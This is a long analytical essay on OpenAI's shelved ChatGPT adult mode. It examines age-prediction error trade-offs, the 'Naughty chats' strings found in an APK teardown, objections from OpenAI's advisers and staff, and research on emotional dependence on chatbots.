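Twelve million is a rough upper estimate of how many minors could have reached erotica at that error rate. Not all of them would have looked for it, and adult mode might have required a further check. The estimate also applies the 12% to all minors, but some give their real age at sign-up and go straight to the teen rules. If half of all minors did so, and the 12% described only the other half, the number would be 6 million. It is unclear from the reports which group OpenAI measured.

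The software can mistake adults for minors as well as minors for adults. Suppose it checks the accounts of 100 minors and 900 adults, and misclassifies 12% of the minors, the rate the *Journal* reported, and 5% of the adults, a figure invented for this example.

- Of the 100 minors, 12 pass as adults and 88 get the teen rules.
- Of the 900 adults, 45 get the teen rules by mistake and 855 keep the adult version.
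- The software has flagged 88 + 45 = 133 accounts, and 45 of them, or about 34%, belong to adults.

A third of the people under the teen rules would be adults, even though the software is right about 95% of adults. The example has nine times as many adults as minors, so the 5% of adults the software misjudges come to 45 people, compared with 88 minors under the same rules. These proportions are fairly realistic. Common Sense Media noted that ChatGPT's claimed weekly users exceeded a billion by September 2026. If about 100 million of them were minors, each account in the example would stand for roughly a million people, and the 45 wrongly flagged accounts would represent roughly 45 million adults.

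TechRadar reported complaints from adults who were stuck in teen mode, including long-standing subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use or questions about topics that interest teenagers could lead the software to classify adults as minors. The article gives no numbers, so the share of wrongly flagged adults could be well above or below 5%.

The example also shows why the *Financial Times* figure is hard to interpret. The software makes 12 + 45 = 57 errors in 1,000 accounts, an overall error rate of 5.7%. If the overall rate were 10%, with the same 12 missed minors, the other 88 errors would be adults classed as minors, and half of all flagged accounts would belong to adults. But software that classed everyone as an adult would also have a 10% error rate, and it would miss every minor. An overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a gate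 protects children.

### Trading one error for the other

Such software typically scores each account on how likely the user is to be a minor, and the company chooses the score above which the teen rules apply. OpenAI has not explained its own scoring, but it has promised to choose the safer version when in doubt, which amounts to setting a low threshold. The table shows what could happen to the same 1,000 accounts at three thresholds. The middle row is the example above, and the percentages in all three rows are invented.

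| Threshold | Minors who pass as adults (of 100) | Adults wrongly flagged (of 900) | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: flag only clear cases | 25 | 18 (2%) | 19% |
| Middle | 12 | 45 (5%) | 34% |
| Low: flag whenever in doubt | 4 | 135 (15%) | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low keeps 8 more minors out of the adult version but puts 90 more adults under the teen rules. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some adults and minors use ChatGPT in the same way. This overlap is probably greatest near the cut-off, because people's behaviour changes little when they turn 18. Better software can reduce both errors, which is what Simo was asking for in December when she spoke of identifying teenagers without misidentifying adults.

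How low the threshold should be depends on what the adult version allows. If it only adds gorier horror stories, annoying 90 adults to catch 8 teenagers may seem excessive. Many people would accept that trade-off if it includes sexual role-play, particularly since the adults can appeal. Adult mode was therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but the adults who had been waiting for it were the most likely to object to that change.

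OpenAI also has a commercial reason to avoid flagging adults as minors. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, users under the teen rules don't see advertisements, while adults on the free and cheapest paid plans may. OpenAI therefore loses some income when it wrongly flags an adult on one of those plans. This is a reason to want published figures on how often it mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults, instead of a general assurance about industry standards, though it doesn't show that OpenAI set the threshold too high.

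### Verification for everyone

OpenAI could have avoided much of this trade-off by requiring every user who wanted erotica to verify their age. The 12 minors who pass as adults in the example would then have to get through Persona's age check. If the check stopped nine out of ten, about one of them would succeed. The software's mistakes about adults would also matter less, because all adults who wanted erotica would take the same check, whether or not they had been wrongly flagged.

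Persona's checks would also produce errors. A selfie alone gives only an estimate of age, which is probably least reliable for people close to 18. An ID gives an exact date of birth, and matching it to a live selfie makes it harder for a minor to use a parent's passport. The strictest version of the check would require everyone to submit both an ID and a live selfie.

It is unclear whether OpenAI intended to require adults to verify their age or to rely on age prediction. Business Today wrote that adult mode would "likely require users to verify that they are over 18", while The Next Web described an approach based on prediction "rather than hard identity checks". Altman's phrase "verified adults" fits the first account better, but the system OpenAI rolled out is closer to the second, since most adults never see a check.

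To comply with local law, OpenAI requires users in some places to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. Elsewhere, OpenAI has argued for predicting users' ages for privacy reasons. Its European blueprint recommends tools that collect as little sensitive personal data as possible and avoid "unnecessary barriers for all users". It also suggests that app stores or operating systems could supply a user's age where possible.

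The argument has some force. In the example, prediction alone would lead at most 45 adults to send Persona a selfie or an ID, while checking every user would involve all 900. Checking only adults who wanted erotica would fall in between, but it would create a more sensitive record. At present, a completed check usually means the software mistook an adult for a teenager. If adult mode required a check, completing one could suggest that the person was interested in erotica. Deleting the images within a week would not remove that information if OpenAI recorded why the user had verified their age.

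Many users object even to the optional check. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Some suspected that it was a first step towards identity checks for everyone. Others feared that OpenAI would train its models on the images. The company denies this, and it would be impossible if OpenAI never receives them. Users cannot check whether Persona deletes the images on time. In September, Altman had called the loss of privacy from ID checks "a worthy tradeoff".

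Age prediction also intrudes on privacy, though less visibly, because the software has to monitor when people use ChatGPT and what they broadly talk about. This includes adults who are never asked for a selfie. Biometric Update, a trade publication, compared the method to YouTube's age inference. OpenAI tells users who dislike the monitoring that they can verify with Persona instead, if the option is available in their settings. It generally isn't for accounts already identified as adult, so those users can only email an objection.

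## The "Naughty chats" code of February 2026 compared with the plan

On 26 February 2026, five weeks after OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, Android Authority's *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026) published three strings from version 1.2026.055 of ChatGPT's Android app that appeared to be for adult mode. Strings are text that an app stores to show users, such as the name or description of a setting.

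1. The name of the setting: "Naughty chats".
2. Its description: "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask." The same string then limits who can have it: "Available to users 18+ only."
3. A notice about age checks: "To help keep ChatGPT appropriate for everyone, some settings require age verification."

In the article, each line has a plus sign in front of it. File comparison programs mark new lines this way, so the text was probably missing from the earlier version that Android Authority used for comparison. The last three digits of the version number seem to count the days of the year, which would date this version to 24 February. The outlet offered only the three strings as evidence and published no screenshot of the setting.

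### How an APK teardown works

Android apps come as APK files, which are compressed archives much like ZIP files. An APK contains the app's compiled code, its images and a table of the text it can display. Developers keep the text separate partly so that the same app can support different languages. In an APK teardown, someone unpacks the file with freely available tools and compares its contents with an older version to see what is new.

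Searching the app's APK for text requires no access to OpenAI's systems. Oversecured's *That AI you confide in may be an open book* describes an AI chatbot whose developer had mistakenly left in the APK a token for using OpenAI's models and a private key to a Google Cloud project. Anyone could extract both with a standard decompiler, which turns compiled code back into a readable form. Display text is even easier to find. Anyone with a copy of version 1.2026.055 could repeat Android Authority's search, so the outlet probably did not invent or miscopy the strings.

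Companies have practical reasons to ship text for features that are switched off. People update their apps at different times, so if OpenAI put a new setting in an update on launch day, many users would not see it for days or weeks. Shipping a feature's parts early avoids this delay, gives translators time to work, and lets employees try the feature in the real app. When many teams work on one app, adding unfinished work switched off is also easier than maintaining a separate copy for every project.

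A company can then turn the feature on from its own servers. The usual method is a feature flag, which works roughly like this:

1. When a user opens the app, it contacts the company's server and identifies the account.
2. The server replies with a list of features and whether each is on or off for that account.
3. The app hides whatever is off. If the company changes a value on the server, the setting appears the next time the app checks, without an update.

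The company can turn a feature on for its own staff first, then for 1% of users in one country, and then for everyone, and it can turn the feature off again. OpenAI has not explained how it would have switched on "Naughty chats", but it often launches features gradually. For example, the *ChatGPT release notes* for 30 October 2026 describe a feature for switching between accounts as "rolling out" to the mobile apps.

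OpenAI also varies access to age verification by account. As of November 2026, its help page on age prediction described a bug that made the phone apps show "Verify age" to some users who could not use it, and OpenAI warned that seeing the option did not make them eligible. Even a visible setting may therefore not work for a user, and text that the app never displays is much weaker evidence that a feature is available.

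The language model also runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can override the Model Spec's ban on erotica with a system message. If adult mode used this method, switching on the setting would save a preference to the user's account, and the server would then send the model a system message allowing erotica. OpenAI could make that message stricter or looser at any time without changing the app. The strings therefore cannot show how explicit ChatGPT's replies would have been, or whether the model would have followed the message reliably.

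### Whether features found this way arrive

The news aggregator FeedBagel's *OpenAI Plans ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Launch for Q1 2026* links to one report that a test version of ChatGPT's Android app contained references to advertising, and to another that OpenAI was starting to test ads in the United States.

Other strings also read as if a feature had already launched. About three weeks after the "Naughty chats" find, Android Authority found the line "Video in ChatGPT is here" in version 1.2026.076. OpenAI had not announced such a launch, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Code Hints at Incoming AI Video Generation*. Developers write text like this for a feature's release, so the present tense in "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language" doesn't mean the setting worked in February.

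Particle.news also passed on reporters' observation that display text often appears close to release. That makes sense, because a company usually has to decide what a feature is called and who can use it before writing the description. But a few examples can't show how often such text leads to a release, because outlets pick the strings that will interest readers, and dropped features get less attention than launched ones.

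Android Authority added its standard warning that features predicted from unfinished code may never reach the public, but also told readers that "we won't have to wait too long" to learn more about the feature. This was a reasonable guess, since OpenAI was aiming for the first quarter of 2026, which had about a month left. But on 26 March, exactly a month after the find, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely.

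### The strings beside Altman's statements

The table compares the strings with what Altman said in October 2025. "Match" means both contain the same condition, "partial match" means they are compatible but one is vaguer, and "silent" means the strings don't settle the point.

| Altman's position | Wording in the strings | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | "Available to users 18+ only" | Match |
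| Erotica only for users who ask for it | "when you ask" | Match |
| Adults must be "verified" | "some settings require age verification" | Partial match |
| "Erotica", which he did not define | "spicier, adult-themed language" | Partial match |
| Text or other media: unstated | "language"; no mention of images, audio or video | Silent |
| Launch in December 2025 | No date | Silent; December had already passed |
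| No content that harms others; different treatment for users in a mental health crisis | Nothing on either | Silent |

The last row is weak evidence that the plan changed. A description of a setting has room for only a sentence or two, and OpenAI would run most protections for users in crisis on its servers anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had also promised to help users reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic", and one wouldn't expect to find that in a settings menu either.

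#### "When you ask"

Altman promised erotica only on request, but didn't specify whether users would turn on a setting or bring up sex in the chat. The strings describe both steps, so an adult would need to have "Naughty chats" on and then ask for erotica. Unrelated requests should still have got ordinary answers with the setting on.

It is less clear what would have counted as asking. A user who writes "tell me an explicit story" has plainly asked, but one who flirts with a character in a role-play may or may not want the scene to become sexual. One request might also cover a whole conversation, or ChatGPT might need a new signal before becoming more explicit. In the role-playing game that Steven Adler described, the AI sometimes started the sexual scenarios. Preventing this depends on how the model behaves during a conversation, so the words "when you ask" don't show that OpenAI had achieved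 that aim.

#### "Spicier, adult-themed language"

Gizmodo called "erotica" a vague term with no technical or legal definition, but it does at least mean sexual material. "Adult-themed language" is even less precise because it could also include swearing and crude jokes, and "spicier" is only relative to what came before.

The description could fit anything from a setting that added some innuendo and swearing, which most people wouldn't call erotica, to one that allowed graphic sexual role-play. The narrowest version would have changed little, because Altman already wanted ChatGPT to flirt with adults who asked, and the Model Spec already allowed steamy stories without explicit detail. The name makes a purely non-sexual setting unlikely, since few people would call a conversation "naughty" just because it contained swearing, but it doesn't show how explicit OpenAI meant the chats to be.

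The word "chats" may be more informative. Altman's "erotica" suggests fiction, such as a love scene in a novel. "Naughty chats" sounds more like a user asking ChatGPT to talk dirty. However, OpenAI calls every conversation with ChatGPT a chat, including one about a novel, so the name doesn't prove that the company had sexual role-play in mind.

#### "Some settings require age verification"

The third string is the hardest to interpret, and its meaning affects how well the plan would have protected minors. It refers to "some settings" without naming "Naughty chats". Android Authority printed it directly below the description, and an 18+ setting is the obvious candidate, but the notice could also cover other features.

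If the notice does apply to "Naughty chats", it can mean two things:

- Every adult has to prove their age before turning on the setting, even if age prediction has already classed them as an adult.
- Only people whom the software has classed as possible minors have to prove their age. Everyone else can turn on the setting immediately.

The first reading fits Altman's phrase "verified adults" much better. It also means that minors whom the software mistakes for adults would have had to pass a second check, with a selfie or an ID, before turning on the setting. Under the second reading, they could have turned it on without that check.

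The wording of the February notice slightly favours the reading that everyone would need an age check. OpenAI's app already had an age check by then. On 21 January, Tibor Blaho posted a screenshot of it in the account settings, and TestingCatalog, a site that covers new and unreleased AI features, reproduced the image. Passing that check only lifted the teen rules. The February notice makes verification a condition for particular settings, which would be a new use for it.

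But OpenAI's description of its age checks suggests otherwise. In January, the company wrote that adults who passed the selfie check would "restore their full access", as if there were nothing beyond the ordinary adult version. The strings would also fit a design in which the app showed the notice only to users under the teen rules who tapped on a locked setting.

### Text only

In March, OpenAI gave *The Wall Street Journal* a clearer description of adult mode than Altman or the strings had provided. Users would be able to have lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not generate explicit images, audio or video, Engadget reported. A spokeswoman called the erotic chats "smut rather than pornography", Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. She also said that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships.

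The *Journal*'s report that adult mode would be limited to text settled a question Altman had left open. That limit fits the word "language" in the second string, which would be an odd choice for a setting that unlocked pictures. But speech is language too, so someone who had only the strings could reasonably have expected ChatGPT's voice mode to become spicier as well.

Tangermann presented the text-only limit as an attempt to keep sexual images of real people off ChatGPT, a problem xAI had failed to control with Grok. The limit avoids most of that risk. But it does much less to prevent children from reaching sexual content, or users from becoming attached to the chatbot, because the companionship ChatGPT offers is already mostly text.

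The distinction between smut and pornography is more about the medium than about how explicit the content is. People often use "smut" for sexual fiction, and Tangermann took the spokeswoman to be comparing the feature to romance novels. Those novels range from stories that leave out the sex scenes to ones that describe every act in detail. OpenAI's description therefore confirmed that adult mode was about sex, which "adult-themed language" had left slightly unclear, but the company still had not said how graphic the content could get.

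OpenAI would also have needed rules for requests that combine ChatGPT's features. If an adult with the setting on asked for an illustration of an explicit scene ChatGPT had just written, ChatGPT would have to refuse. A user might also have the app read the scene aloud, which would turn permitted text into audio. The reported scope doesn't cover cases like this. OpenAI was describing the release it was then planning, so it may not have ruled out images or voice permanently.

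### What reporters added to the strings

Android Authority found "no direct clues" about how the app would check ages, but thought there was a good chance that the setting would use age prediction and Persona. This was a sensible guess, because OpenAI had launched that system a month earlier and had little reason to build another for a single setting.

The outlet went further elsewhere in the article, writing that the strings "make clear" that the setting would remove some of ChatGPT's language and behavioural guardrails. The description implies looser rules for language but doesn't mention any other behaviour. The headline called the setting a toggle, which is probably right but still a guess, and "pornification" is a stronger word than anything in the app.

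By the next day, other outlets were reporting some of these guesses as facts. TechBriefly (2026) wrote that the code "confirms that age verification would be mandatory", although the string shows only that some settings require it. The article also wrongly named Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag, as Android Authority's parent company, perhaps from mixing up two outlets' reports. Çıtak (2026), in *ChatGPT’s adult mode to be called “Naughty Chats”*, wrote that users not verified as adults "must submit a selfie via Persona" and that this was required for the adult features.

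Çıtak also described the feature as "strictly opt-in and disabled by default". None of the three strings specifies a default, but this is probably right, because a setting that "lets" ChatGPT do something new usually starts switched off, and an 18+ feature that was on from the start would have been hard to defend. Still, OpenAI could have turned the setting on for all verified adults without breaking the promise in its description, since users would have had to ask for the content anyway.

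Both articles added that nobody could activate the feature yet. Android Authority had called it "upcoming" but did not describe trying to switch it on. The claim that nobody could activate it is plausible, since no outlet reported using the setting, but the strings can't confirm it.

A day later, *Want to chat with ChatGPT about more “playful” topics* (Claire, 2026) kept the distinction that the other two articles had dropped. It quotes the strings in full, says there was no clear evidence of how the feature would work, and presents the link to age prediction and Persona as speculation. All three articles relied on the same strings, so together they provide no more confirmation than Android Authority's report alone.

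Without these additions, the find shows only that by late February someone at OpenAI had named an 18+ setting and written a description of it for users, and that the company had included the text in a public version of its app. This is stronger evidence than an executive's promise on X, because it shows that employees were working on the product. But companies also write text for features they are still debating, and the *Journal* reported in March that people inside OpenAI were still arguing about the risks of adult mode. The strings therefore don't show that OpenAI had finally decided to launch it.

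### OpenAI's response and other sightings

Android Authority's article contains no comment from OpenAI, though some follow-up coverage could suggest that the company had responded to the find. TechBriefly wrote that OpenAI "stated" that the mode would activate only on request, and Çıtak wrote that Altman had "confirmed" it. TechBriefly traced the wording to remarks Altman made in 2025, months before anyone found the strings. He was describing his plan and could not have been confirming what Android Authority later found.

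In March, Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company was delaying the launch of adult mode. The quoted remarks don't mention "Naughty chats". The outlet itself connected the two, writing that it had found evidence in February of such a feature for the upcoming adult mode.

The "Naughty chats" strings were still very likely part of the erotica plan. It was the one plan for sexual content OpenAI had announced, and the strings likewise limited the feature to adults and had ChatGPT wait for a request. They also appeared in the quarter when OpenAI had said adult mode would launch. The main alternative is that "Naughty chats" was a separate, milder setting for ChatGPT's tone. This is possible because OpenAI lets users adjust the chatbot's personality, but a separate 18+ setting for mildly rude language would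 have been confusing just before the launch of adult mode.

DreamGen, which sells its own AI service for stories and role-play, reported a flag called "CitronMode" in ChatGPT's interface code. OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, gives "mode Citron" as OpenAI's internal name for the erotica project. If DreamGen was right about the flag, it links ChatGPT's code to the plan more directly than the label "Naughty chats" does.

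DreamGen's post is undated, so it is harder to know how much this adds. In it, DreamGen mentions "Naughty Chat" and expects ChatGPT to become less restrictive fairly soon, so it probably wrote the post between the discovery on 26 February and the shelving on 26 March. In that case, it may not have got the name from press coverage of the shelving. But DreamGen has a commercial interest in the subject, and a flag's name shows only that a project exists. When DreamGen tested ChatGPT with a "spicy" conversation for the same post, the chatbot repeatedly refused to take part.

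It is unclear how long the "Naughty chats" strings stayed in the app. Android Authority examined version 1.2026.062 about a week after the version with the strings. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Build Hints at State-Aware Memory, Revamped Editing in APK Teardown* summarised Android Authority's findings, which included new image-editing tools and a way to return users to the screen they had left. The coverage of version 1.2026.076 was about video. Teardown reports concentrate on what is new, so unchanged strings would probably not have appeared in either report.

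OpenAI's own notes are no more helpful. APKMirror's *What's new in ChatGPT 1.2026.118* reproduces the official list of changes for that version, which probably dates from late April, as "Minor fixes and improvements". A company could add or delete an unused setting without mentioning it in a note like that. APKMirror keeps copies of Android apps for download, so anyone could search the later versions for the three strings. But finding them in April would not show that the project was still active, because developers often leave old text in an app long after they stop working on a feature.

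The settings OpenAI describes for adults in November 2026 do not include "Naughty chats". OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that the teen rules end and that additional settings and features may become available. The content setting it names is "Reduce sensitive content", which adults can turn on if they want ChatGPT to be more careful.

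## Warnings from advisers and staff, and the evidence on dependence

In January 2026, the month before the "Naughty chats" text turned up in late February, OpenAI's outside advisers unanimously objected to adult mode, and the company dismissed a vice president who opposed it. The public learned of both events later, through *The Wall Street Journal* and outlets that summarised its reporting.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
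|---|---|---|
| The Expert Council holds its first session with OpenAI | Early October 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
| Altman's erotica post surprises OpenAI's staff | 14 October 2025 | March 2026 |
| OpenAI dismisses Ryan Beiermeister | Early January 2026 | By 11 February 2026 |
| The council opposes adult mode | January 2026 | In outline in February 2026, in detail by mid-March |
| "Naughty chats" text ships in the Android app | About 24 February 2026 | 26 February 2026 |

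Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) gives the date of the dismissal. The fuller account of the council was out by 16 March, the date of the OECD incident database entry *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that the *Journal*'s February story had already mentioned that the council wanted OpenAI to reconsider. So people who read about the strings in February could have known that the plan had opponents inside the company, but probably not how united the advisers were.

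### The Expert Council

OpenAI introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, a few hours before Altman promised to allow erotica. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI "for all ages". The members had met OpenAI's teams in person the week before.

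The announcement lists six members, while Engadget reported a council of eight. The six include researchers on digital mental health and child development, and a health philanthropist who began as a paediatrician. None of their biographies mentions research on sexuality, so the council was probably better equipped to judge risks to teenagers and distressed users than the ordinary effects of erotica on adults.

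It had no veto. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote in the announcement.

Altman gave employees no warning of his post, The Decoder reported, and the timing caused frustration because the company had just presented its well-being advisers. The post surprised executives too, according to Tangermann. The idea was already in OpenAI's developer guidelines, so it can't have been new to everyone. The surprise may have been mostly about the public promise and its December deadline.

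In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on the project. The members objected unanimously, arguing that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. The Decoder says in its introduction that they "voted", but the rest of its article and Engadget's report describe only unanimous warnings, so there may have been no formal vote. One member, whom neither outlet names, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT.

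OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite its members' concerns, according to The Decoder. The advisers still had some room to influence how adult mode would work, but apparently little say in whether it would exist. OpenAI's published terms allowed this, but a company that cites outside experts as evidence of its care deserves less credit for consulting them when it overrides all of them on a question within their remit.

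### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy and led the team that writes rules and safeguards for the use of its products. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. The company said the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation that she had discriminated against anyone "absolutely false" in a statement to the *Journal*.

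Before she was fired, she told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not keep adult content away from teenagers well enough, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI praised her contributions and said that her departure was not related to "any issue she raised" at the company.

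Beiermeister's objections came before the dismissal, but that doesn't show they caused it. Neither Gizmodo nor Landymore describes the alleged discrimination, so outsiders can't judge OpenAI's stated reason either. Landymore invited readers to "read between the lines" about a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started in early 2025, but offered no evidence that it played a part in the dismissal.

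Her objections matter regardless of why she left. As head of product policy, she would normally have known a good deal about how well the safeguards worked, and she had doubts about the age gate two months before the press reported its 12% error rate for minors.

### The objections and the replies

The council's argument about dependence applies to adults as much as to teenagers, so better age checks would not address it. Unlike a romance novel, a chatbot doesn't end, may remember what the user likes, and is available at any hour. Someone who gets both sexual attention and comfort from it may start turning to it in a crisis instead of to other people, and their attachment makes a bad response more dangerous. This seems to be the reasoning behind the phrase "sexy suicide coach", and it holds only if sexual chat deepens the attachment and the chatbot fails the user in a crisis.

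OpenAI addressed the second part in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. If so, 20–35% of the earlier failures remained. The figure also covers only ChatGPT's replies and doesn't measure whether users became less attached or came to less harm. OpenAI's answer to the first part was weaker, a promise that ChatGPT would encourage real-world relationships.

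Employees raised further risks, including compulsive use, according to The Decoder. People can use a chatbot compulsively without loving it, as they do with slot machines, and sexual reward on demand is an obvious candidate for such use. Altman had denied in October that OpenAI was "usage-maxxing", but a product can be habit-forming even if nobody designed it to be.

Staff also worried that users would drift towards more extreme content. People might get used to milder material and ask for something stronger, or the model might go along with small escalations or introduce them, as in the role-playing game that Steven Adler's team investigated in 2021. Altman's promise to keep forbidding content that harms others would limit how extreme the content could get, but users could still drift up to that limit, and OpenAI was having trouble training the model to stay within it.

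The employees' remaining worry was that erotic chat would displace friends and partners. A chatbot lover is never tired or in a bad mood, and a user who gets used to that may find relationships with people more difficult. In *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences*, Pearson and Curtis (2025) suggested that satisfying sexual chats might reduce the motivation to look for a partner, but might also help people understand their own sexuality and be more open with others.

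OpenAI admits that no age-prediction system is foolproof, and so concedes the council's point that some minors would get through. That admission does not settle how many would be acceptable.

All these replies relied on the principle that adults should decide for themselves. OpenAI told the *Journal* in March that it still believed in "treating adults like adults". This is a good answer to people who simply disapprove of erotica, but a weaker one to the argument about dependence, because a dependent user may no longer be choosing freely and may be the last to notice. The strength of the principle as a defence therefore depends partly on how often users become dependent.

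### OpenAI's own trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied that question together in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose.

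People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were worse off on all four measures at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The regression coefficients for daily time were:

- 0.10 for emotional dependence on the chatbot, on a scale of 1 to 5
- 0.04 for problematic use
- 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4
- −0.05 for socialising with real people, on a scale of 0 to 5

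These are correlations, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Most participants were light users, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and their dependence started low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

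The randomised comparisons support the council's argument less clearly. Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less emotionally dependent (a coefficient of −0.06), and the differences faded among heavy users. However, a typical personal prompt was about what the participant was most grateful for, which is very different from sexual role-play.

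At the same amount of daily use, text users became more dependent than users of either voice. OpenAI planned to limit adult mode to text, and the trial gives no reason to think that this limit would make users less attached.

The trial also bears on OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT would point users towards real relationships, which the model was already doing in 2025. By an automated count, about 23% of its messages in the text condition reminded people of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested social activities. The people who used it most still socialised less. The trial had no version of ChatGPT without the reminders, so these people might have socialised even less without them. But the behaviour OpenAI was offering as a safeguard had not removed the pattern that worried its researchers.

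The trial gave safety researchers at OpenAI the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. The company did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The criticism was partly fair because the study had no control group, but 981 people is not a small sample for a month-long experiment.

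### What a friendlier chatbot does

A later experiment varied the chatbot's behaviour, which gets closer to showing cause and effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave people versions of one model that differed in how much they tried to form a relationship. The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The version that tried hardest to form a relationship joked, claimed feelings and confided in the user, while the one that tried least was cold and formal.

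In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation for comparison. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics.

The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment. On 100-point scales, people who used them reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and about 6 points more intention to seek AI companionship in future, than people who used the colder versions. They also found the chatbot more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, even as their desire for more of it grew.

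Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When emotional topics were added, it was one extra person for every 11. The pattern appeared over four weeks and is an early sign of possible dependency, not a diagnosis.

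Despite the attachment, relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People assigned to emotional topics ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the researchers thought this might reflect a missed benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing emotional topics.

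There is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment, but little evidence that the average user suffers from it. This doesn't refute the council's warning, which was about rare and terrible outcomes. A trial with a few thousand carefully monitored volunteers is far too small to measure whether a chatbot makes suicide more likely.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became most attached to moderately warm versions of the chatbot, and the most intense version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A chatbot therefore doesn't need to act like a lover for people to become attached to it. An ardent one might even produce less attachment, but no one in the trial had sexual conversations, so it can't confirm this. The personality that could "act like a friend" is the feature in Altman's October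 post most similar to what the trial tested. The finding gives some support to Amanda Askell's view that AI relationships deserved more concern than erotica.

### Surveys of romantic and sexual use

Direct evidence on sexual chat is much weaker. Pearson and Curtis wrote in January 2025 that "AI sexting is a phenomenon yet to be formally studied". The later review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* still described research on romantic chatbots as being at an early stage and reliant on observational data. Neither of the large trials assigned anyone to erotic chat.

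Surveys show that romantic and sexual chats with AI are common. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) summarises a survey of 2,969 American adults by Brian Willoughby of Brigham Young University and colleagues. Nearly 19% had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, and 7% had masturbated while doing so. Among those who had used such chatbots, about a third found the chats sexually arousing, and roughly 16% had sexual conversations with AI at least once a week.

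People who chatted with AI partners or used AI pornography scored slightly higher on depression and slightly lower on life satisfaction, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, religious attendance and social media use. Dolan calls the effects small but gives no sizes. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether chatbot use led to depression or depression led to chatbot use. They also combined romantic chat with pornography in this comparison, so it is hard to draw conclusions about sexual conversation alone.

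Evidence for displacement comes from a related survey, the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, which questioned 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. It found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Such use was associated with less stable relationships and poorer communication. This is also a correlation, and the institute acknowledges that people in failing relationships may look for comfort elsewhere. Willoughby worked on both surveys, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

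In the earlier survey, people in committed relationships were more likely than single people to use romantic chatbots, which complicates the picture of lonely people retreating from human contact. But about one in five users said they would rather communicate with the AI than with a real person, which is closer to what OpenAI's employees feared. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being.

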